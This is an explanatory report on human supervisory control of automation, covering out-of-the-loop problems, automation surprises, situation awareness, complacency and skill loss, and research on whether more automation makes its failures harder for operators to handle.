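# Out-of-the-loop problems and automation surprises: lessons from human supervision of automation for autonomous robots

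## What is left for people to do when a machine is in control?

When a machine takes over a task, people usually stay on to supervise it. An airline pilot who engages the autopilot stops moving the flight controls, but still has to enter the route into the flight management system (the computer that guides the aircraft along a programmed path), change the route when air traffic control assigns another runway, and check that the aircraft goes where the crew intended. The pilot also talks to the controllers, monitors fuel, weather and terrain, watches for faults in the automation, and decides when to switch it off and fly by hand. Operators of power stations and chemical plants, drivers of partly automated cars, and people who look after robots do much the same work.

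Engineers call this work supervisory control. A person sets goals for an automatic system, watches it, and steps in when needed to give new instructions or take over. Between interventions, the system runs on its own under restricted conditions, whereas in direct remote control the person commands every movement.

Supervising well depends on situation awareness. Endsley, in *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, divides it into three levels: perceiving what matters, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. A pilot who reads 9,000 feet on the altimeter has the first level. The pilot has the second if they know that the nearby mountains are higher than that, and the third if they foresee that the aircraft will hit one of them on its present descent.

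Two problems recur in this work. A supervisor is out of the loop when they no longer control the process and have lost awareness of it, and so are slow or poor at taking over. An automation surprise occurs when automation acts, or fails to act, contrary to what its operator expected. In Endsley's slides, the pilot's version is "What is it doing now?" Being out of the loop is a state of the supervisor that can last for hours without harm if the machine keeps working, whereas a surprise happens at a particular moment, and can happen even to someone who is watching closely but misunderstands how the machine works.

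Out-of-the-loop problems and automation surprises can each lead to the other, as they did in the 1995 crash near Cali, Colombia. The highly experienced crew of a Boeing 757 accepted a late change of runway and asked to fly to a radio beacon named Rozo. Their map marked Rozo with the letter R, so they entered R into the flight management system. In its database, R stood for a different beacon, Romeo, near Bogotá. The aircraft banked left, away from Cali. The pilots were busy with other tasks and took more than a minute to notice that they were off course. They then spent several minutes working out what had happened and turned back towards Cali, while the aircraft went on descending. They knew their altitude, but Endsley finds no indication that they knew how close the terrain was. Poor monitoring let the surprise grow, and resolving it took attention away from the descent. One accident cannot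 show how common this sequence is, and the crew also had to cope with a rushed change of plan and with names that differed between map and computer.

### Who acts and who knows

The word "loop" comes from control engineering, where a controller senses a process, acts on it and senses the result. According to *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving* (Merat, Seppelt and colleagues, 2018), one of the earliest uses of "out of the loop" is in a 1972 American patent for automated aircraft control. There the phrase concerns who acts, because a computer directs the aircraft and the human controller is left out. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) interprets the psychologists who formalised the concept in the 1990s as writing mostly about an information loop, that is, about who knows what is going on.

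A person can be in one of these loops but not the other. Merat and colleagues, a working group of researchers and carmakers, base their definitions for driving on this distinction, asking whether the driver physically controls the car and whether the driver is monitoring the situation. Monitoring, in their sense, requires both watching the situation and understanding how it will develop.

| | Monitors the situation | Does not monitor it |
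|---|---|---|
| **Controls the car** | In the loop: ordinary attentive driving | Out of the loop: daydreaming at the wheel |
| **Does not control the car** | On the loop: watching while the car drives | Out of the loop: reading while the car drives |

A daydreaming driver is hard to classify. Drivers can lose awareness this way with no automation in the car, so most writers on automation reserve "out of the loop" for people who have handed over control. Merat and colleagues also warn against treating the cells as strictly separate. For example, a car that steers itself but lets the driver feel the steering forces through the wheel keeps the driver partly in the control loop.

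The distinction matters whenever someone offers "a human in the loop" as a safeguard. An operator who must approve every machine action is in the control loop by design, but the approval adds little if the operator has no way to judge the actions. Wilson and colleagues object that people find the phrase reassuring although it doesn't specify what the human sees or can change. They would drop it for most decision software, which has nothing resembling a loop. They accept it for remotely supervised robots, in which information flows from the sensors to a controller and commands flow back to the motors.

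### Levels and stages of automation

A machine can be in control to different degrees, and researchers commonly measure this in two ways. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, set out a ten-level scale for how work is divided between a person and a computer. The table lists the levels in the wording that later became usual, using the example of an underwater robot arm that has to take a nut off a bolt.

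| Level | What the computer does | The robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The operator steers every movement |
| 2–4 | Lists all the options (2), narrows them to a few (3) or recommends one (4) | A screen shows possible grips; the operator chooses one and moves the arm |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves | The arm waits for a yes before it grips |
| 6 | Acts unless the person objects within a set time | The arm displays its next grip and starts after five seconds |
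| 7 | Acts, then always reports | The arm removes the nut and logs the result on the screen |
| 8–9 | Acts, and reports only if asked (8) or only if its own program calls for a report (9) | The operator may never hear about a nut that took three attempts |
| 10 | Acts without involving the person | The arm works with no channel to an operator |

If the operator is looking elsewhere and does not respond, the arm waits at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. From level 7 upwards, the operator can no longer prevent an action, and the levels differ in how much he or she learns about it afterwards.

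This scale deals mostly with choosing and acting. It has little to tell about a machine that only gathers or interprets information. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore split a task into four stages, each of which a designer can automate to a different level. For the arm they look like this:

- **Acquiring information:** cameras and force sensors find the nut and measure the pull on the gripper.
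- **Analysing it:** software works out from the pull whether the nut is still on the thread.
- **Choosing an action:** the arm should give the nut another half turn, or lift it away.
- **Carrying it out:** the motors make the movement.

Two robot arms with the same amount of automation can leave their operators with very different jobs. In one case, the arm finds a nut and determines whether it is loose, while the operator decides what to do and drives the motors. This operator is in the control loop but depends on software to know what is happening. In the other case, the operator studies the video, sees that the nut is loose and points at it, and the arm does the rest. This operator knows what is happening, at least at the moment of pointing, but hardly acts at all. Some researchers combine the stages of a task that a machine covers and its authority in each into a single measure of how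 much of the task it does, called the degree of automation.

Cars have their own scale of automation, from 0 to 5, set out in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) by SAE International, an association of engineers. Three of the levels matter most for supervision.

- **Level 2, partial automation:** the car steers and controls its speed while the driver must watch the road throughout and step in as needed.
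- **Level 3, conditional automation:** the car does all the driving under limited conditions, and the driver may stop watching but must take over when the car issues a takeover request, a signal asking a person to resume control.
- **Level 4, high automation:** the car does all the driving under limited conditions and also deals with its own failures there, so that nobody has to take over.

The international standard *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (ISO/SAE International, 2021) assigns the "fallback" to the person at Level 3 and to the system at Level 4. A Level 3 car may still stop in its lane if the person does not respond.

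These levels describe the role that the designers intended for the driver, whatever the driver actually does. SAE International gives the example of a driver who neglects to watch the road while cruise control is on but still has the role of driver. Likewise, a person reading messages at Level 2 is still the driver under the standard, although Merat and colleagues would consider that person out of the loop. Many people also misread the scale. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) studied how car users, manufacturers and policymakers use it and found a gap between what it offers and what these groups understand or need, though the researchers add that a clearly better scale is hard to propose.

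### Bainbridge's argument

None of these scales shows whether people can do the remaining work well. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that they often cannot. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants, where operators monitor continuous industrial processes. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had prompted calls to design operators out of such systems.

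Her argument begins with a designer who regards operators as unreliable and inefficient, and so automates as much as possible. Designers make errors too, and these stay in the system after the operator's tasks have gone. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, whether or not people are good at them, and the designer may have given little thought to supporting the operator in doing them.

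People mostly monitor the machine, and take over or call a more experienced colleague when something goes wrong. Taking over requires skill at the controls. In studies that Bainbridge cites, experienced operators brought a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while beginners made it swing back and forth around the target. This skill fades without use, so after a long period of monitoring, an experienced operator may handle the process like a beginner and may be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from their own clumsy correction. Yet operators take over when something is already wrong with the process, which requires more skill than usual.

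Operators' knowledge also fades, because people learn how a plant behaves by controlling it and seeing the results, and they recall best what they use often. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants of the time were relying on operators who had learned the work by hand, and that the next generation would not have that experience. Operators also need a current picture of the process. On manual plants, they sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but an operator responding to a sudden alarm doesn't have that time.

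Monitoring is harder than it looks. Bainbridge pointed to laboratory work on vigilance, in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. The plant therefore needs automatic alarms, and then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Bainbridge called monitoring "an impossible task" for a deeper reason. If a company installed the computer because it makes better and faster decisions than people do, the operator cannot check those decisions as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

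Some parts of this argument apply more widely than others. The claim about checking decisions applies to machines whose correct behaviour is hard to recognise, and much less to a robot arm that drops a nut in plain view. The points about skill and knowledge apply wherever a person must occasionally take over. Bainbridge ran no experiment of her own and drew on other people's studies and on experience of plants. Strauch's *Ironies of Automation*, a 2017 tribute that borrows her title, counted some 1,800 scholarly works citing her paper by late 2016, which is a measure of its influence. As evidence that she was right, Strauch, who had retired from the US agency that investigates transport accidents, cites later research and accidents in which the same difficulties appeared.

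Bainbridge wrote that a system should shut itself down where doing so is simple and cheap. For systems that cannot do this, such as an aircraft in flight, she proposed that operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impossible. Nobody can program a simulator with a fault that nobody has thought of, so training has to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Training also has to replace the practice that the job no longer gives, so Bainbridge suspected that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need a person, may require the most spending on training.

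## Why do people lose track of a process they no longer control?

Bainbridge argued that monitoring is hard and that skill fades without use. Endsley similarly divides the out-of-the-loop problem into loss of skill and loss of situation awareness. Supervisors may lose situation awareness because they monitor poorly when their vigilance falls or they become complacent, because automation changes the feedback they get, or because they take information in passively. These causes need different remedies. Shorter watches may help someone whose attention is fading, but do little for someone who reads every display without thinking about what the readings mean.

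*Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) reviews an analysis by Jones and Endsley of 143 incidents that working pilots reported to an American aviation safety reporting system. The most common error of awareness was a failure to monitor, and the most common reason for that was distraction by another task. Vigilance problems and over-reliance on automation came up less often. But pilots file these reports voluntarily and explain their lapses from memory, and a pilot who had stopped paying attention may sincerely remember having been busy. Separating the causes requires experiments that measure what a supervisor knows.

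### Measuring awareness

People cannot know what they have missed, so asking them how aware they feel doesn't work well. Freeze-probe tests instead check what they know about the process. In the best-known version, Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the experimenter stops a simulation at an unpredictable moment, blanks the displays and asks questions about the situation. The experimenter then scores the answers by comparing them with the simulation's true state when it stopped.

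Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025), in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, give a detailed example. Their 31 participants worked on a set of flight-like tasks designed by NASA: watching dials and lights, answering radio calls, keeping two fuel tanks at the right level, and monitoring an autopilot that sometimes failed. Every one and a half to two and a half minutes the simulation froze, and participants answered 18 yes-or-no questions, six for each level of awareness. The questions came at random from a bank of 91. For the fuel tanks they ran along these lines:

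- **Perception:** is this pump switched on?
- **Comprehension:** is the fuel in this tank rising? To answer, a participant must know the state of every pump connected to the tank and how the pumps combine.
- **Projection:** will the tank fall below its lower limit in the next 30 seconds?

Small differences in score on this test are hard to interpret, because guessing gets half the yes-or-no questions right. The test also depends on memory, so an operator who knows which dial to consult but does not remember its last reading scores badly, even though they might still cope well. Finally, the test requires freezing the task, which is impossible in a real aircraft in flight.

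Smith and colleagues therefore tried to predict the scores from recordings of brain activity, eye movements, heartbeat, breathing and skin conductance. On a scale where 0 means no better than guessing the average score and 1 means perfect, the predictions rated 0.36 for the total score, 0.26 for projection, 0.14 for perception and 0.00 for comprehension. The recordings gave some indication of how aware a person was overall, but the model could not predict whether the person understood the situation.

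### Falling vigilance

In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth ran the classic vigilance experiment to find out why radar operators missed faint signals. For two hours, people watched a pointer move round a blank dial in equal steps and had to respond whenever it made a double jump. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour, about 26% in the second, and only slightly more after that.

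Researchers disagree about why people's attention lapses when they monitor a process. One explanation is that too little happens to keep them alert. Consistent with this, Gawron (2019) notes in *Is Something Wrong?* that stimulants, loud noise and the threat of an electric shock improved detection in vigilance studies, as did stronger, longer and more frequent signals. The other explanation is that sustained attention is hard work and tires people. Endsley's slides cite research in which people rated the workload of monitoring as high, which boredom alone does not easily explain. Both explanations could hold at once, because a dull task can still take effort.

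Watching a blank dial for a double jump of its pointer differs greatly from working in a control room, where readings have meaning and the operator usually has other work. Fading vigilance is most plausible as a cause when a person watches a quiet system for a long time with little else to do. Many laboratory studies of automation last less than an hour, so they provide little evidence about monitoring at the end of a night shift.

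### Complacency

A busy supervisor has to divide attention among several tasks, so it makes sense to check a machine less often if it has worked well so far. In this report, this counts as complacency when the supervisor checks the machine less often than its actual reliability warrants.

In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh reported what they called the first empirical evidence that complacency about automation harms performance. Participants did a tracking task and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. When the automation missed a fault, the participant had to catch it. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. A clear difference emerged after about 20 minutes. The constant-reliability groups caught roughly a third of the automation's failures, and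 the variable-reliability groups caught roughly four fifths. Other participants, who had only the engine gauges to watch, detected failures very efficiently whether or not reliability varied.

That last result is evidence against boredom as the explanation, since the people with the least to do performed best. It suggests that the competing tasks drew attention away from the gauges, and that people were more easily distracted when the automation behaved consistently. In a related experiment that Gawron describes, participants caught 70% of engine malfunctions when they did the engine task by hand and less than 40% when they monitored automation doing it. Pilots caught less than 60%, so flying experience did not solve the problem.

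In *Situation Awareness and the Future of Automation*, Endsley concludes that the more automation a system has, and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely its supervisors are to be aware of critical information and able to take over. Endsley calls this the "automation conundrum". Making automation more reliable can therefore make the remaining failures harder to handle.

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) observed directly whether people checked an automated aid, rather than inferring it from missed failures. Engineering students supervised a simulated space capsule's life-support system, helped by software that diagnosed faults. Each reading stayed hidden until a student clicked on it, then appeared for ten seconds. Most diagnoses took two to four readings to verify, so the record of clicks showed whether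 a student had looked at enough evidence before accepting a diagnosis.

In two earlier studies with this kind of set-up, 21% and 75% of participants acted on a wrong diagnosis from the aid. Most of them had not checked every reading they needed. The tendency was stronger among people who had never seen the aid fail, for instance during training. Manzey and colleagues found in their second experiment that a failure of the aid affected people more strongly than a run of correct diagnoses, which is an argument for letting trainees see it fail.

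However, more checking would not have prevented every error, because some participants opened the readings that contradicted the aid and still followed it. Some seem to have discounted the evidence, while others apparently looked at the numbers without taking them in, which Manzey and colleagues call a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect. Both groups would appear attentive in eye-tracking data or a click log.

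Some researchers have asked whether certain people are prone to complacency. Gawron describes an experiment in which Prinzel and colleagues gave 40 students a questionnaire about their attitudes to automation, then had them monitor an automatic system while doing two manual tasks. Students who scored high on "complacency potential" were worse at monitoring. But the questionnaire may largely measure absent-mindedness. The same students were also worse at tracking a target by hand, where there was no automation to trust, and scores on the questionnaire correlated strongly (0.71) with scores on another about everyday lapses, such as failing to notice road signs.

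### Passive processing

A supervisor can look at the right display at the right time and still not understand it. Someone who controls a process has to predict what it will do, choose an action and compare the result with the prediction, but someone who only watches can see the same numbers without doing any of this. In *Situational Awareness in the Commercial Aircraft Cockpit*, Adams and Pew describe awareness as something people construct through mental effort that their other tasks also need. On this view, automation weakens awareness by removing the control tasks that prompted people to make this effort.

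Endsley and Kiris tested the idea in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Participants made decisions in a simulated car-navigation task with help from an expert system (a program that applies stored rules to recommend a choice). The experiment compared five levels of control.

| Level of control | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Manual | The person, without help |
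| Decision support | The person, after seeing the system's recommendation |
| Consensual | The system, if the person agrees |
| Monitored | The system, unless the person vetoes |
| Full automation | The system alone |

The expert system then failed, and all participants had to decide unaided. Endsley and Kiris timed their decisions and used questions to test two levels of awareness: whether participants had perceived the relevant information, and whether they understood what it meant for the decision.

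After the automation failed, people who had worked under full automation took longer to decide than people who had decided manually throughout. The delay was smaller at intermediate levels of automation. Awareness followed a similar pattern, but only partly. People who had relied on automation perceived the facts of the situation about as well as the manual group, but they comprehended less of what those facts implied.

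Endsley and Kiris concluded by elimination that the shift from active to passive processing was the most likely cause of the difference between groups. Participants should have missed facts if falling vigilance or complacency had made them stop paying attention, but they did not miss them. Every group saw the same information, so a change in feedback could not explain the difference. Loss of skill is also an unlikely explanation, because the experiment was too short for participants to lose any.

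The argument is good but incomplete. Because the expert system is usually right, a participant may read all the facts but not bother to think them through. Perception scores would not reveal this complacency, which concerns the reasoning rather than the readings. Some participants in the study by Manzey and colleagues did something close to this when they saw contradictory readings and discounted them.

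Gawron describes a study by Kerstholt and Passenier in which 30 maritime students diagnosed faults on a simulated ship. One support system required them to enter the relevant values before it gave advice, and the other made the diagnosis by itself. Both gave the same advice, but students with the fully automatic system took more incorrect actions. When the experimenters removed the support, students who had used the interactive system also diagnosed faults in a more structured way. These results fit the passive-processing explanation, but entering values also forces people to look at them, so the study doesn't show whether the students benefited from thinking about the fault or just from checking the values.

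David Kaber's dissertation, *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, varied how much of a task the machine did and the share of time it did it. Thirty people ran a simulation that was automated for anywhere from none to all of the session. The share of time under automation had little effect on their awareness compared with the level of automation. So what a supervisor does while the machine runs may matter more than how long it runs, at least within a laboratory session.

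### Missing feedback

Automation can also remove information that a person used to get from doing the work. Endsley distinguishes between intentional and unintentional changes of this kind. An intentional change occurs when, for example, a designer takes a reading off the display because the operator supposedly no longer needs it. Kaber and Endsley, in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, give an example of an unintentional one. In the 1980s, a Boeing 747 over the Pacific gradually lost power in one engine. A pilot flying by hand would have felt the aircraft pull to one side. The autopilot corrected for the pull, and the crew did not realise what was happening until the autopilot could no longer compensate. The aircraft fell thousands of feet before the crew regained control.

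Operators can also lose feedback without noticing when a warning system fails, because its silence normally means that all is well. Kaber and Endsley cite the 1987 crash of a Northwest Airlines MD-80 in Detroit, in which the crew tried to take off without setting the flaps and slats on the wings. The warning system that should have alerted them had failed, so they heard the same silence they would have heard if the flaps and slats had been set.

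The best evidence on feedback comes from Colin Kessel and Christopher Wickens at the University of Illinois. In Wickens and Kessel (1977), *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload*, the same people both controlled and monitored a system, and they detected failures modestly faster when controlling. In *The Internal Model*, Kessel and Wickens then gave the two roles to different people. Eighteen students had to notice changes in a simple system in which a cursor followed a moving target on a screen. Some steered the cursor with a joystick, while others watched an autopilot steer it.

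About five times in each 150-second trial, the experimenters changed how the cursor responded to steering. Before the change, pushing the stick partly set the cursor's speed and partly its acceleration. Afterwards it set almost only the acceleration, so whoever was steering had to anticipate much further ahead. Participants pulled a trigger when they noticed the change, and after six seconds the system returned to normal without announcement.

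The students who steered detected the changes faster and more accurately. On a score that combined speed and accuracy, their advantage was about five times as large as in the earlier experiment. Kessel and Wickens attribute this advantage partly to the feel of the task, since people who are steering notice their own hand working differently. They can also test a suspicion by nudging the stick and watching the result. People who are only monitoring have just the picture on the screen, though they have more attention to spare for it.

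In a follow-up experiment that Gawron describes, detection did not get worse with a joystick that offered no resistance, so the force on the hand apparently does not explain the advantage. Information from the participants' own actions may still explain it, because they could sense where their hand was and remember what they had just commanded.

Controlling a process by hand does not always help people notice failures. Ephrath and Curry, also covered in Gawron's review, had 15 professional pilots land a simulated aircraft in zero visibility, with some axes flown by hand and others by the autopilot. The pilots were slower to detect failures on the axes they were flying themselves, and they missed failures only on those axes. Fuld, Liu and Wickens (1987), in *The Impact of Automation on Error Detection*, gave nine participants a visual decision task and also found that they discriminated errors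 better in automatic mode. In manual mode, the participants reported more workload and were more reluctant to report an error.

Gawron favours the engineer William Rouse's explanation that controlling a process helps people detect failures if it gives them relevant cues and leaves them enough attention to use those cues. Otherwise, it only adds to their workload. Following a cursor meets both conditions, but landing a large aircraft in fog may not. Giving a supervisor something to do will therefore not improve awareness by itself, and could reduce it if the task is unrelated to the failures that matter.

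The visibility of a failure can matter as much as who is in control. Gawron cites simulator tests in which Vreuls and colleagues studied two kinds of autopilot failure during the final approach. When the autopilot slowly steered the aircraft off course, pilots missed 5 of 216 failures and took about 7 seconds on average to detect the rest. When it simply stopped working, they missed 39 of 216 and took about 16 seconds. An autopilot that stops working has no visible effect on the flight until the aircraft begins to drift. Pilots missed fewer failures when the cockpit had a caution light.

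### Loss of skill

Taking over also depends on the skills a person still has. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues examined hand-flying separately from the thinking behind it. Sixteen airline pilots flew routine and non-routine scenarios with different amounts of automation in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, while the researchers graded their flying and asked what they were thinking about.

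The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and fly by hand was mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised. They struggled more often and more seriously with the thinking that manual flight requires: keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigational step, and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose thoughts wandered from the flight more often while the automation was on did worse on these tasks.

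A company that responds to skill loss by scheduling more hand-flying may therefore be training the wrong skill, unless pilots also switch off the map and navigate for themselves. The link with wandering thoughts fits the idea of passive processing, since a pilot who keeps track of the flight is practicing navigation even with the autopilot engaged. But this is a correlation among 16 people, and the study did not test them before their years of automated flying, so it can't show how much skill any of them had lost. The contrast between manual and cognitive skills may also be smaller in a process plant, where manual control largely means predicting how a slow process will respond.

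Kessel and Wickens add evidence that manual skill helps people who only watch. After three days, they moved some students from steering to monitoring. These students detected changes better than beginners at monitoring, while a comparison group that had spent the same three days monitoring showed no such gain. Students who moved from monitoring to steering had a small advantage on the first day, but it was gone by the second. In the published version, *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems* (1982), they suggest that people with manual experience use different perceptual cues when monitoring. These results support Bainbridge's worry about the generation of operators that never learns to do the work by hand. However, the task was far simpler than running a plant, and although the benefit lasted at least a few days, there is no evidence on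 whether it lasts for years.

### Causes or labels?

Some researchers reject the vocabulary used in much of this work. In *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004), Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel object that terms such as "complacency" and "situation awareness" replace one label with another. For example, an investigator might say that a pilot missed a failure because the pilot had lost situation awareness, then cite the missed failure as evidence of that loss. Such an explanation fits every accident, so it cannot be proved wrong, and it describes no process in enough detail to be measured.

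Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected more specifically in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that a missed failure does not prove that somebody checked too rarely, because a supervisor with several things to watch cannot watch them all at once. If the best schedule allows one look at a gauge every five minutes, and a fault shows on it for one minute at a random time, even a perfect supervisor will catch only one fault in five. To show complacency, a researcher has to compare how often the person looked with how often an ideal monitor would have looked. The 1993 experiment on constant and variable reliability counted detections, so by this standard it showed a drawback of reliable automation but not complacency.

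Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that these constructs are "viable" and "empirically supported". They argue that situation awareness is distinct from performance, because a researcher can compare what a person believes with what is true, regardless of what the person then does. Someone can understand a situation and still choose badly, or misunderstand it and succeed by luck. On complacency, they cite studies that recorded where people looked and found that they looked less at the raw information when automation was handling the task.

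The evidence that these terms explain behavior, rather than just rename it, is stronger for awareness than for complacency. Endsley and Kiris found that comprehension fell while perception did not. That result could have been different, and it would not have appeared if "low awareness" were only another name for slow decisions. The link between comprehension and slow decisions is still a correlation, because nobody manipulated comprehension directly to see whether decisions slowed down. For complacency, evidence that people look less does not establish that they look too little. The simulation that Manzey and colleagues used comes closer, because it defines which readings are necessary to verify a diagnosis. But whether verifying every diagnosis is worth the time depends on how often the aid is wrong and how serious a mistake would be.

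After an accident, investigators usually have no freeze-probe scores and no ideal schedule of checks to compare with. Calling the crew near Cali complacent because they were slow to notice the wrong turn would be circular. An explanation would have to establish what else they had to attend to, what the displays showed, and how soon a well-trained crew with the same workload would have checked.

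## Does more automation make its failures harder to handle?

Endsley and Kiris found that people made decisions more slowly after full automation failed than after partial automation failed. Some researchers generalize that the more of a task a machine does, the better the work goes while the machine functions and the worse it goes when the machine fails. Christopher Wickens and his colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues give the example of software that helps surgeons navigate inside a patient's body. While it works, a more automated version should make surgeons faster and more accurate, with less effort. If it breaks down or makes an error, surgeons who used the more automated version should do worse than those who used a less automated one.

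Testing this rule requires comparing at least two degrees of automation, not just automation with purely manual work, and taking measurements both when the machine works and when it fails.

### Combining 18 experiments

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey combined the results of 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. The experiments used different tasks and measures, and effect sizes were available for only a few, so the researchers could not average the results in the usual way and converted them to ranks instead.

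1. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation. Manual work got rank 0. A condition ranked higher if the machine covered a later stage of the task, had more authority within a stage, or both.
2. They ranked the same conditions by outcome, for example by how well people performed. Two conditions got different ranks only if the difference between them was statistically significant, and otherwise shared a rank.
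3. They calculated how well the two rankings agreed, using a measure called Kendall's tau.
4. They averaged the taus of all experiments that had measured the outcome, and tested whether the average differed from zero.

Tau compares every pair of conditions. If *C* is the number of pairs in which the more automated condition has the higher outcome, and *D* the number in which it has the lower one, tau is *C* − *D* divided by the number of pairs, with a correction for ties. A tau of 1 means that the outcome always rises with automation, and −1 that it always falls. Suppose an experiment has three degrees of automation, and people recover best from a failure at the lowest degree and equally badly at the other two. The more automated condition has the lower outcome in two pairs, and the third pair is tied, so tau is −2/√(3 × 2), or about −.82.

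| Outcome | Mean tau | Experiments | Direction as automation increases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | .509 | 16 | 12 up, 3 no relation, 1 down |
| Performance on return to manual control | −.337 | 9 | 5 down, 3 no clear relation, 1 up |
| Situation awareness | −.294 | 11 | 5 down, 4 no relation, 2 up |
| Workload as rated by participants | −.242 | 12 | 6 down, 4 no relation, 2 up |

These numbers measure how consistently an outcome rises or falls, not by how much, so a mean tau of −.337 does not mean that people performed a third worse. An experiment in which performance fell slightly at each step counts as much as one in which it fell sharply. Small experiments also pull the average towards zero, because they rarely find significant differences and so produce many ties.

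The benefit for routine work is well supported, but the costs are less certain. Onnasch and colleagues used one-sided tests, which check for an effect only in the predicted direction, and got p-values of about .03 for return to manual control and just under .05 for awareness. Two-sided tests would have doubled both values, putting them above the usual .05 threshold. The awareness result also combines experiments that asked participants about the situation with experiments in which researchers inferred a loss of awareness from errors, such as following wrong advice. Dekker and Hollnagel's complaint about circular explanations applies to the second kind.

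### Where the harm might begin

Onnasch and colleagues also looked for a point where more automation becomes especially risky. They picked out six experiments that compared automation for analysing information with automation for selecting actions, and found a mean tau of .68 for routine performance and −.90 for return to manual control. They attribute this to people staying aware of the situation when they choose actions themselves. On this view, software that only reports a loose nut to a robot arm's operator does less harm than software that also selects the action of giving it another half turn.

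However, only two of the six experiments had measured return to manual control, and teams that included Onnasch and Manzey ran both. The −.90 is the average of those two results. The researchers also found the boundary after the fact, while checking several possible influences, including participants' expertise, the number of tasks and the design of the displays. The boundary is a reasonable hypothesis for designers to test, but two experiments cannot establish it.

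Endsley and Kaber (1999) found in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* that the effects of automation depended on which functions the computer took over. Thirty people ran a simulation that automated different combinations of functions, among monitoring displays, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. Having the computer carry out the selected option helped most while the automation worked, but made people worse at recovering when it failed. Automating the selection of options lowered workload and raised situation awareness, but improved performance only slightly. When person and computer generated options together, they did worse than either did alone.

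So the harm to recovery came from automating a later function than we would expect from the proposed boundary. In the meta-analysis, this experiment has a tau of .025 for return to manual control, which looks like no effect. A single ranking from less to more automation hides the different effects of automating each function.

### Testing licensed operators

The laboratory evidence that more automation makes failures harder to handle comes entirely from students. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning identified four of the 18 experiments whose participants were not students: two with military personnel, one with air traffic controllers and one with airline pilots. Only the experiment with controllers measured return to manual control, and it found no relation with the degree of automation. The three that measured awareness found no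 relation either.

Greg Jamieson, an engineer at the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning, a researcher at the Halden nuclear research project in Norway, tested professionals in a more realistic setting. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020) used a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the operation of a whole nuclear plant. Eight licensed crews of three carried out procedures with the help of software. Each crew worked through four scenarios, one with manual procedures and three with increasing degrees of automation.

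Each scenario began with a routine test of the pressure relief system, which took about half an hour. The crew opened and closed 16 pilot valves and checked that the relief valves closed properly. One relief valve stuck open, and the procedure software could not continue. The crew was supposed to close a separate block valve. The stuck valve caused trouble again when a second fault, such as a leak or a failed pump, brought the pressure relief system back into use, and a third time when the reactor shut down automatically.

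Jamieson and Skraaning found no significant differences in response time, task performance or workload between crews with more and less automation when they handled the stuck valve. If the lumberjack effect applied here, crews with more automation should have done worse. Their measure of awareness rose with automation, and this trend accounted for about 30% of the variation in scores.

Jamieson and Skraaning had seen similar results before. Their slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), apparently describe the same experiment and date it to 2002. The slides also describe an earlier experiment, in which automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on awareness, workload or performance after failures. Its participants were mostly engineers who worked alone and did not have to use the software, so it provides weaker evidence about crews. In a third,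 exploratory study, automation brought a simulated plant from a cold start to half power. The researchers searched for moments when operators had fallen out of the loop and found 17 probable cases. Plant experts examined these cases, and the conclusion was that the expected loss of performance was absent.

### Was it a proper test?

Wickens and colleagues welcomed the use of real operators but argued that the experiment could not refute the lumberjack effect. They raised five objections, and Endsley later supported four of them.

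The measure of awareness is the weakest part of the experiment. After each scenario, operators rated how important eight measurements, such as temperatures or pressures, had been, and the researchers compared their answers with those of plant experts. Wickens and colleagues object that an operator may know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. This objection is hard to answer. They also suspect that the ratings reflect general knowledge of the plant, which is less convincing because the same operators, with the same general knowledge, worked at every degree of automation. Endsley adds that operators may have worked out what had gone wrong by the time they gave their ratings. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the stuck valve was a recurring problem, and that experienced operators keep track of such things as they work. This makes the ratings more believable,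 but doesn't show what the operators knew when the valve first stuck.

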